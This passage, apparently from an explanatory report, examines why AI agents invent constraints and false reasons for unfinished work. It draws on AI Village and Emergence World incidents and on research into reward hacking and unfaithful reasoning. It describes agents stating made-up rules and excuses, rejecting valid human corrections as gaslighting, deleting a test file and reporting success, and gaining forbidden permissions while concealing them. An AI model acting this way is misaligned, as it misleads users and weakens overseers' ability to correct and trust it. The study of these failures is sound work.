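floomf2653 believes that GLM-5.2's framing and the new rule led Opus 4.6 to default. The timing fits, but other details weaken the explanation. Opus 4.6 had already refused a relayed demand for its mana at 2:24 pm, an hour before GLM-5.2 announced a campaign, because it wanted to hear from the user directly. When it finally ruled out repayment, it argued that paying would "gut my balance and directly contradict my goal". The rule may have hardened a decision that Opus 4.6 would have reached anyway to protect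 its balance.

The framing also confused Claude Opus 4.5. The day before, it had passed one user's demand on to another user. When it found its own message, which contradicted the story the group had since agreed on, it suspected that someone had hacked it. GLM-5.2 accepted this suspicion as another example of the pattern it was tracking.

### When agents correct one another

Other agents can also stop an error from spreading. floomf2653 mentions that the Village agents had earlier intervened when Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook its trouble with a graphical interface for a threat. In the sabotage game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it was a saboteur. Opus 4.5 noticed at once, and Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs.

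That correction did not last. Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat, some agents could not find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, Sonnet 4.5's confident denial had prevailed over an accurate log. A second agent's agreement adds little unless that agent checks the original record instead of relying on what the first agent told it.

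Corrections from people can fail as well. The agents voted Claude Code out of the game after it had a technical failure. The next day, an administrator confirmed that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document that they had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, they took the correction for gaslighting, though Kozobarich adds that they usually accept human corrections without trouble. Opus 4.5 later wrote a history of the Village in which it praised the agents for choosing "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A later agent that took this praise as guidance would have learned to trust the group's records over its principals, which would make every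 other mistake in those records harder to correct.

### Rules in Emergence World

Agents can also make real rules if someone has given them the authority. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days under a short constitution. They can propose new rules, which pass if at least 70% of the agents vote in favour. In a town where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents added 32 articles to the constitution. These are not invented constraints under the definition used here, because the designers allowed the agents to make rules.

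The simulation became widely known for an agent called Mira, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash in a town with a mixture of models. Press reports said Mira had voted to delete itself under a rule it had helped to write. The source for the vote is Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which says Mira "cast the decisive vote for her own removal". In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Verdict reports that Mira also voted to remove its partner.

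Accounts of the rule's origin conflict. ThePrint quotes The Guardian as reporting that other agents "autonomously drafted" an "agent removal act" because they were worried about the pair's behaviour. *AI Bots Placed In Virtual Town For 2 Weeks Go Apesh*t* claims that Mira hallucinated the rule, and reproduces a Channel 4 News post that cuts off at "based on a rule it had…".

The claim of hallucination is hard to reconcile with how the simulation works. Removal by vote was one of the two ways an agent could die, and the program that carries out removals acts only on proposals. A rule that Mira had only imagined would not have removed it. It is unconfirmed whether Mira helped draft the real rule, and neither the paper nor the company's summary says that it did. Akkil and colleagues have released the records of votes and proposals, which should show who proposed the rule.

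Flora, another agent in the same town running on Gemini 3 Flash, provided a much clearer case of an invented rule when it announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE", although the agents had rejected that article. In a separate case, 37 hours after a proposal had failed, an agent that had voted on it claimed that it had passed. The researchers caught both false claims by comparing them with the database of proposals. The agents could have made a similar check, since they had tools for listing proposals and reading the constitution. The paper does not report whether any of them did, or whether any obeyed the rejected article.

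## Why models produce reasons that nobody gave them

The database of proposals shows that Flora's Article 15 was not in force, but not why Flora announced that it was. Invented constraints have four plausible causes: imitating human writing about work, repeating what was rewarded in training, saving computation, and staying consistent with earlier output. These causes can act together, and no published study seems to have separated them for invented constraints. Most of the evidence comes from related behaviour, such as cheating on tests or explaining answers to quiz questions.

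### Imitation

In pretraining, the first stage of its development, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing, including bug trackers, release notes and messages from people putting off work. After a list of 15 bugs and 4 fixes, a human developer might well write that the rest will go into the next release. A model trained on such writing gives that sentence a high probability, even if the current project has no releases and the model has no motive for avoiding the work.

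Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners, contains a case that fits this explanation. A user asked whether some code needed to insert a dummy reply between two consecutive user messages. The model said no and explained that the dummy replies were a way to save money on repeated text. Then it reversed itself and claimed that Anthropic's API rejects two user messages in a row, quoting documentation to that effect in its reasoning. When the user told it to test the claim, the API accepted the messages. Anthropic describes the quotation as outdated and recalled from memory, so the model had apparently presented an old rule as a current one.

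Models also justify answers with unsound reasons before anyone has trained them to be assistants. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B gave contradictory answers with plausible arguments for 3.25% of question pairs, compared with 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had been further trained as an assistant. The comparison is rough because the model versions differ, but it suggests that later training is not the only source of such arguments.

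Imitation explains how an excuse is worded better than it explains when the excuse appears. Human developers also report finished work, with phrases such as "all 15 fixed", so something else must make an excuse more likely at a particular moment. The imitation explanation would lose much of its support if fully trained agents often produced excuses that pretrained models rarely produced on the same half-finished tasks.

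### Reward

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program. If it scores partial work higher when the work comes with an excuse, training can make the model more likely to do part of a task and give an excuse for the rest.

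Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent earns 1 for fixing all 15 bugs and 0 if it tries and fails. A full attempt succeeds with probability p and takes effort worth c, so its average value is p − c. A partial fix with an excuse earns v if the grader accepts the excuse, which happens with probability a, and 0 otherwise. If, for simplicity, the partial fix takes no effort, its average value is a·v, and it is the better choice for the agent when a·v is greater than p − c.

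| Assumptions | Full work, p − c | Partial work with an excuse, a·v |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, c = 0.1, v = 0.7, a = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Checking cuts a to 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| No checking, and effort costs nothing (c = 0) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

With an effort penalty of 0.1, the excuse is a better choice than full work only if the grader accepts it more than about 71% of the time. The grader can therefore miss some false excuses and full work will still be the better choice. The excuse is more attractive on hard tasks, because full work is less likely to succeed.

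The calculation so far explains why an agent would do only part of the work. For it to also make up a reason, the grader has to prefer the invented reason to a plain admission. If the grader accepts "I fixed four and left the rest" only half the time, the admission earns 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the imaginary release. A grader who treated the two alike would still encourage partial work but would not give the model any extra reward for lying about it. The model doesn't have to calculate any of this, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

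Anthropic compared the pretrained and final versions of Mythos Preview, which bears on whether such behaviour comes from pretraining or later training. It collected transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both versions continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the pretrained one, but deceived and concealed slightly less. In some cases Anthropic found training data that had rewarded closely related behaviour.

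An invented constraint could belong to either category in this result, because leaving work undone resembles cheating and giving a false reason resembles deception. Anthropic did not measure invented constraints separately. It also warns that the transcripts may already have contained subtle misbehaviour before the cut, and that the pretrained model would then have been continuing it.

In two training episodes from the same system card, a model apparently catered to a grader. In one, the task forbade macros, but the model used them and then set an unused variable called "No_macro_used" to True. In the other, it had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported success on the five tests without mentioning the deletion.

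Anthropic examined these episodes with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a grader, although the model's written reasoning did not. This is suggestive, but Anthropic did not test whether these internal signals influenced what the model did. The invented distinction between removing and modifying is also a permission rather than a limit.

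A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks with different graders. One grader would only read the excuse, while the other would look for its source in the instructions and files. If both copies invented constraints equally often after training, reward for accepted excuses would be a poor explanation of why models invent them.

### Pressure to save compute

Nolan's article in Fortune gives two explanations of how the cost of computation could make models do less. One comes from Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon. He says the people who graded answers during training tended to prefer longer ones, which looked more thorough, so models learned to write at length. Long answers are expensive, so developers then pushed models to be concise. According to Singhal, if they push too hard, models quietly do less than the user asked.

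Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, told Fortune that models learn to solve problems without using too much compute "for obvious economic reasons". This implicit goal can conflict with the user's instructions.

Both men gave a reporter their expert opinion, without measurements, and neither was discussing invented constraints in particular. But the mechanism fits the example above. Pressure to save compute raises c, and the last row of the table shows that, with these numbers, the excuse scores higher only because effort is penalized. Claude Code's lower default effort in March 2026 applied the same kind of pressure after training.

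Saving compute explains why an agent stops early but not why it gives a false reason, since the true account, "I stopped after four", is shorter than an invented story about a release. Mythos Preview also kept using compute after it had finished an optimisation task, running about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. A model that had simply learned to save compute would not have run them.

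More thinking doesn't reliably prevent made-up reasons either. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of contradictory answers rose slightly. On some questions, the model declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller limit, but reasoned for longer under the larger one and hallucinated reasons to answer Yes or No. The compute explanation would gain support if developers varied only how heavily training penalizes tokens and found that heavier penalties led to more invented constraints.

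### Consistency with earlier statements

A model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has mentioned an upcoming release, later replies that assume one fit the conversation better than replies that don't.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models reconsidering a question were more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it than when it was hidden. This effect disappeared when the researchers told the models that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The models then changed their answers in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that was not significant. Seeing an answer in the text was evidently not enough to make a model keep it.

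This could explain why Stellman's agent kept proposing deferrals, while a fresh chat that read the same conversation as a document readily spotted the pattern. It may also partly explain why the bank agent would not drop its story about system problems even after it had the customer's balance.

Consistency with a model's own earlier words can't explain the first excuse in a conversation, such as the one-device policy in Cursor's email. It also doesn't always make a model keep an explanation, since Mythos Preview abandoned two explanations of the dummy replies within one short exchange. A researcher could test how much consistency matters by taking a conversation in which an agent has invented a limit, attributing that message to another agent, and letting the model continue. If the invented limit persisted just as often, consistency with the model's own words would not be the reason.

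### Reasons that leave out the cause

Any of the four causes could make a model write an excuse that had no influence on how much work it did. A post-hoc rationalisation is a reason the model produces to fit a choice that something else has already determined. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it misrepresents what produced the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added misleading features to prompts. For example, they made the position of the right answer follow a pattern, or attributed a suggested answer to an expert. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

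In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic adapted the method to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young (2026) summarises the study in *Lie to Me*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, a visual pattern and information that the model was not supposed to have. An honest account of the model's reasoning would mention any hint that changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that did not mention the hint's influence were longer on average than the ones that did.

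Further reinforcement learning made the models somewhat more faithful, but the improvement levelled off. In a separate test, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases. Training had changed what the models did without making them disclose it, so the chain of thought may not show the real cause of an excuse.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 openly available models. When a hint influenced an answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 don't hold for every model. The figures also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young classified the same responses using three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

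A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. Final answers may also omit it because they are much shorter than the thinking. In addition, a keyword can match a sentence that mentions the hint without admitting its influence. In either case, a user who reads only an agent's final report will miss much of what the agent wrote about its reasons.

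These experiments mostly show models leaving out a real influence. An agent with an invented constraint goes further and supplies a false one.

### Rationalisation without a hint

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for rationalisation in models' answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the comparison in the first, such as "Is A south of B?" and "Is B south of A?" A model that answers No to both has contradicted itself. The researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model answered one question correctly far more often than the other and its errors matched a general lean towards Yes or No on questions of that type.

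In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered No because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it again answered No, but on the grounds that "south of" could not be meaningfully applied to places on different continents. In effect, it invented a restriction on the comparison and applied it only to the question where the facts did not support No. It answered the second question wrongly in 126 of 200 attempts.

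Such pairs were uncommon in the better models. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Letting the models answer "N/A" reduced the rate slightly for most of them but did not eliminate it, so the lack of that option does not fully explain the pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether the answer or the reasons came first. Different wording may lead a model to recall different facts, and those facts may lead to different answers. The researchers favour rationalisation because the models' internal activity partly revealed the lean towards Yes or No before the reasoning began, and because models sometimes changed a fact, such as a film's release date, in whichever direction supported the answer.

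### Reasoning towards a trained preference

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to give copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct preferences in several kinds of choice, then told them to act against those preferences. One copy, for example, earned rewards for recommending a smaller immediate payoff over a larger later one. At test time, its prompt contained principles that required the opposite.

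As training went on, the copies followed the principles less, and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated more of their reasoning as motivated. Motivated reasoning starts from a fixed conclusion, then emphasizes whatever supports it and downplays whatever doesn't. In one case the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward. It argued that it "may not even need it in a year", although nobody had given it any reason to think so.

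The reward depended on the choice and on correct formatting, not on the quality of the reasons, so a model may produce excuses even without a grader who accepts them. Training can make a model prefer less work, and when an instruction demands more, the model may come up with reasons that fit this preference.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought can accurately record a biased process. If an agent persuaded itself step by step that a nonexistent release was coming, its transcript would still be faithful.

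The experiment was limited to one small model from 2024, and the researchers ran each version once. The main prompt asked the model for its view of the right answer before it worked through the principles, which makes rationalisation more likely. With a stricter prompt the model obeyed more often, but in most of the settings it still obeyed less as training went on. No real developer would train a model only on rewards that contradict its later instructions, and the study does not show whether a small share of such rewards would have a similar effect.

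### Choices that form before the reasoning

Three interpretability studies from 2026 examined models' internal activity to find out when a choice forms. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied a choice that matters for agents, whether to call a tool. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity, to predict this choice for two small reasoning models. Before either model had written any reasoning, the probe scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

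The researchers then computed the average difference in the model's activity between cases that led to a tool call and cases that didn't. Adding this difference to the model's activity made a tool call more likely, and subtracting it made one less likely. At the strongest setting, adding it changed the model's choice in 21% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and subtracting it changed the choice in 11% to 58%.

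One of these interventions produced an invented constraint. A user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the tool for finding one required only a city. Normally, the model called the tool. When the researchers pushed it away from tools, it wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, in which it noted that the tool's description gave "New York, NY" as an example and speculated that the system might expect a state. It then told the user that it needed the "city + state". The researchers know that their intervention, not the format of the city's name, changed the model's choice.

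The salon case is unusual, however. Two judge models labelled each response by how the reasoning had changed. Among the changed choices on which both judges agreed, they found invented facts or assumptions in 108 of 161 cases where the model was pushed towards using a tool, but in only 4 of 88 where it was pushed away from one. Models pushed towards inaction mostly hedged at length or wavered. The judges could give each response only one label, so they could have labelled an invented requirement inside a long, hesitant argument, like the one about Pleasanton, as hesitation. Still, the study is much stronger evidence that models invent support for acting than that they invent limits to excuse inaction.

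*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports similar behaviour in five small models that had no special training in reasoning. When the researchers pushed one model towards the wrong answer about a sentence on sport, it claimed that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and reasoned correctly from that claim. In other cases, the models stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

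Both studies have a weakness as evidence that the model chooses before it reasons. The researchers kept applying the push while the model wrote its reasoning, so the push may have worked partly by changing the reasoning, not only by changing an earlier decision. A probe can also succeed because the question makes the outcome predictable. If a prompt offers no suitable tool, for example, it is easy to guess that the model won't call one.

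Cox and colleagues also tested how the written reasoning affected models' answers. When they replaced it with three dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a misleading argument on one task, more than half of every model's answers changed, so even models that could answer without the written reasoning still followed it when it led to a different answer.

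How much the reasoning matters also depends on how hard the task is. On logic problems, where the models in this study needed to work through the steps, the probes predicted answers much less accurately. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in two large reasoning models. On questions that mostly required recall, probes could identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before its text gave any indication of it. On hard science questions, the text and the internal signal developed together. On the study's measure of mismatch between the two, where 0 means none, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easy set and 0.012 on the hard one. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

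Models therefore don't always decide first and reason afterwards. When an agent works out from test results that it lacks the access to fix a bug, the reason it reports may be the one that led to its conclusion. But deciding whether to continue with 11 more bugs requires little calculation, so it may resemble the easy questions more than the hard ones. None of these studies tested that decision.

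### Why a confession is no better evidence

When a user challenges an invented deadline, the agent often admits the invention, for example by writing that no deadline existed and that the pressure was self-imposed. The user can check the first claim against the project's instructions and files. The second claim is about what caused the behaviour, and it has the same weaknesses as the original excuse.

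All four causes can also produce a confession. Human writing contains many apologies that blame haste, graders may reward a contrite reply, a short admission takes little computation, and agreeing that there was pressure is consistent with what the agent said earlier. The user's question may also have supplied the explanation, for example by asking why the agent was in such a hurry.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows why asking a model about its past choices can mislead. The researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options. Nothing in the transcript recorded a choice, and every run had reached the same internal state, so the model had not settled on any particular option. When the researchers later asked what it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. After they wrote a specific secret choice into the model's context beforehand, the model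 assigned that option a probability of about 99.9% when answering.

The model's explanations followed the same pattern. When the model had only made a choice, its explanation fitted whichever option it had picked. When the researchers had supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, it gave the supplied reason. Models can therefore report a reason that is already in the context, but an agent with no such record has to construct one. An agent whose chain of thought mentions a token shortage can truthfully say that it wrote about one, though it may be wrong to say that the shortage determined what it did.

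Models have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote part of a model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say those words. Models usually disowned them. Claude Opus 4.1 did so less often if the researchers had planted the matching concept in its internal activity before the inserted words. Planting the concept afterwards had no such effect. The model was apparently checking the words against its earlier state, but the researchers could fool it by altering that state.

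A model's internal activity sometimes contradicts the reason it states. An early version of Mythos Preview used a workaround to gain permissions it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself after running. The model wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic calls that explanation technically plausible. But during the clean-up, internal patterns associated with strategic manipulation were active, and the translating tool's output described the step as a way to avoid detection.

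This is better evidence than the model's comment because it doesn't rely on what the model wrote. But the tool that produces the descriptions can misinterpret the patterns, and an active pattern need not have caused the action. To find the cause of an excuse, researchers would have to change one suspected influence, such as a token count or a grader's instructions, rerun the agent many times from the same point, and see whether the excuse changed.

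### How far the comparison with people goes

People also give sincere but false reasons for what they do, which psychologists call confabulation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what influenced them, so they report a plausible influence instead. In one study they described, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered.

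Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced experiments on choice blindness in 2005. Participants looked at photos of two faces and chose the more attractive one, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photo. Many didn't notice the switch and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

The shoppers gave a respectable reason and left out what had influenced their choice, much as language models do when a hint influences their answer.

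The comparison with people is limited, because people who explain themselves with common beliefs about human behaviour are at least applying them to a human. A model learned those beliefs from text about people, and they may not fit a system that doesn't get tired or go home in the evening. Stellman's agent blamed "velocity pressure" for its unverified scripts. That would be a reasonable guess about an overworked programmer, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be true of a model.

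A model can also have a written record of its choice, whereas participants in the photograph experiments had only their memory of the face they had chosen. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapts the experiment to 15 language models by telling each model that it preferred the response it had rejected, while its actual answer remains in the conversation. A model that accepted the switch would be overlooking text it could read, so failing memory would not explain the mistake. In a new session, however, an agent may have only a summary of what it did, so its account of its motives is a guess about a transcript it can't see.

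Finally, the causes of a model's excuses are easier to investigate than those of a person's. Researchers can't return a shopper to the moment before she chose and move the stockings, but if they have the full transcript and the same version of the model, they can restore the conversation, remove the hint or the token count, and generate the next message hundreds of times.

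## Why invented reasons convince readers

Researchers can rerun a conversation hundreds of times to find out where an excuse came from, while the person who receives it usually has one message and other work to do. If the message says that 11 bugs must wait for the next release, the reader can easily judge how well it is written, but that isn't evidence that the release exists.

A model writes a false limit the same way it writes a true one, by choosing likely words to follow the text so far. It can produce a version number like "v1.5.8" as easily for a release nobody has planned as for one in the project's files, so the tone and detail are much the same in both cases. When Sonnet 4.5 misjudged how much context it had left, it still gave exact figures.

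Invented limits also tend to resemble common real ones. Projects have release schedules, and owners put code off limits. Many paid services restrict the number of devices on an account, so Cursor's customers had little reason to find a one-device policy odd. Models also imitate human excuses, and people mostly give excuses they expect others to accept.

Checking a limit takes longer than reading it. A user can confirm that a release exists by finding one line in a release plan, but has to search every place that might mention a release before concluding that there isn't one.

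### A hundred stated limits

Suppose agents state 100 limits to a user, 70 real and 30 invented, and both kinds read equally well. A well-written limit then has a 70% chance of being real, the same as any of the 100, so the user would have to check it, not just read it closely, to learn whether it is real.

Now suppose the user checks every limit against its sources and finds support for 95% of the real limits and 5% of the invented ones.

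| What the user learns | Real limits | Invented limits | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit reads well | 70 | 30 | 70% chance that it is real |
| The check finds support | 66.5 | 1.5 | 98% chance that it is real |
| The check finds no support | 3.5 | 28.5 | 89% chance that it is invented |

Evidence multiplies the odds that a limit is real by how often it turns up for real limits, divided by how often it turns up for invented ones. Fluency is equally common for both, so the odds stay at 70 to 30. A successful check multiplies the odds by 95 divided by 5, or 19.

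The check is less useful to someone who can't see every place a limit could come from. If a customer can find support for only half of the real limits, because the rest are in a system prompt, they will find no support for 35 real limits and 28.5 invented ones. The chance that a limit without visible support is invented then falls from 89% to 45%.

Checking limits against a memory file that mixes the agent's guesses with the user's own rules can make invented limits look real. If the agent has already written 40% of its invented limits into that file, a check that doesn't separate guesses from rules will find "support" for 12 of them, and a supported limit will have only an 85% chance of being real.

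### When a check is worth the time

Accepting an agent's excuse without checking it can be reasonable, because checking can take more time than it saves. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a user loses L minutes by accepting an invented limit and M minutes by overriding a real one, and that a check takes c minutes. A user who accepts every stated limit loses an average of 0.30 × L minutes per limit. A user who checks each one and acts on the result loses an average of c + 0.015 × L + 0.035 × M. Checking therefore saves time only if c is less than 0.285 × L − 0.035 × M.

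If either mistake wastes an hour, the check is worth doing when it takes less than 15 minutes. Searching the repository would usually be quick enough, but waiting a day for a colleague to confirm a release date might not be. If either mistake wastes only 4 minutes, the check has to take less than one, so a sensible user will accept many small excuses without checking them.

If overriding a real freeze on payment code could lose the user ten hours, the net benefit of overriding is negative. The user does better to accept the limit, or to ask whoever supposedly set it, than to override it because a search found nothing.

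In practice, users have to guess L, because they never see the result of the work that the agent skipped.

### What researchers have tested

The direct evidence that people believe the limits agents invent comes from incidents. Several of Cursor's customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions over a policy that did not exist, so they very probably believed it was real. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read an agent's stated limits, some real and some invented, and say which ones they believe.

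Experiments in which agents invented rules show what agents claim, but they do not show whether people believe those claims. In the bank study by Rodríguez and colleagues, a language model played the customer, and KnownLieBench also used simulated customers. The experiments on human readers concern favours, quiz answers, news headlines and computer programs, so applying their results to invented constraints requires an inference.

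### An empty reason at the copying machine

Popular writers exaggerate the oldest of these experiments more often than the others. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked to go ahead of each person. One group heard only the request. A second also heard "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing, since everyone at a copying machine has to make copies. A third heard the request followed by "because I'm in a rush".

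The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

| Favour | No reason | "I have to make copies" | "I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the informative one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small requests by habit if the request has the usual form of a favour plus a reason, and think about the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

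Later books and articles often mention only the first row and present "because" as a magic word. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, combined both rows and found agreement of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the rush. The 12.5-point gain from the empty reason has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance. The 33-point gain for small favours is a little over twice its standard error, but Gelman warns that a study with such small groups and so many possible comparisons will produce some large differences by chance.

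A partial replication failed to reproduce the finding. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same kind of request in three studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Two of the studies included requests from the original experiment, and neither reproduced its result, although Folkes had changed some of the wording and conditions. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the popular one.

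An invented constraint is more like the rush than the empty reason, because it would justify the missing work if it were true. The rush was also invented. After making the request, the experimenter went back to a table and counted the other person's copies, which someone in a hurry would be unlikely to do. The people at the machine could not have known this, and when the favour was large, agreement rose from 24% to 42% with the false reason. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that a plausible lie works even when people are thinking.

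It is also unclear which row fits a user whose agent has skipped 11 bugs. The undone work may be a large loss to the user, but accepting the agent's excuse takes no effort at the time.

### Longer explanations and confident wording

Explanations from language models can raise people's confidence without improving their judgement. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are now several generations old.

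The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a participant gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

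In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version had about 9 words, just the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

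The participants had little besides the model's explanation to judge by. Most lacked expertise in the subjects, and they were told not to look anything up for the short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the answer that the model's explanation favoured 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases and the model in 39%.

A customer reading about a company's policy is in a similar position. If longer explanations also convince customers more, an agent that adds why the policy exists, when it took effect and which accounts it covers will be more convincing than one that only states the policy. Each added detail also gives readers with access to the records something else to check, so the details should make an invented rule more convincing mainly to people who can't look it up.

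### Explanations for false claims

Wrong claims also become more convincing when a model explains them. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people in the United States to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also saw explanations written by GPT-3.

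One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. A reader can't tell from such details whether the event took place, just as a user can't tell from a version number whether a release is coming.

A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines (a regression coefficient of 0.71) and lowered belief in true ones (−1.72). Adding an explanation strengthened both effects, with further changes of 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones. This comparison is the most relevant to invented constraints because it separates the effect of giving a reason from the effect of making the claim.

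Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This result is less secure because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and honest explanations may have had less room to change ratings. If people already lean towards the right rating, an honest explanation can move them only a little further, whereas a deceptive one can move them most of the way across the scale.

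Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by the deceptive explanations. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it when it came with a deceptive explanation. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a persuasive explanation could have raised both their belief in the headline and their rating of their own knowledge.

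An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), found no significant difference between honest and deceptive explanations in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. This fits the assumption, in the example of the 100 limits, that true and false reasons read equally well. But the researchers had discarded explanations they considered unsuitable, including many to balance the sample, so the result does not show that a model's unfiltered explanations would be as similar.

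The earlier version also included 610 people who rated trivia instead of headlines, and its example of a trivia item is wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The final version reports results for the headlines only.

### Training on human approval

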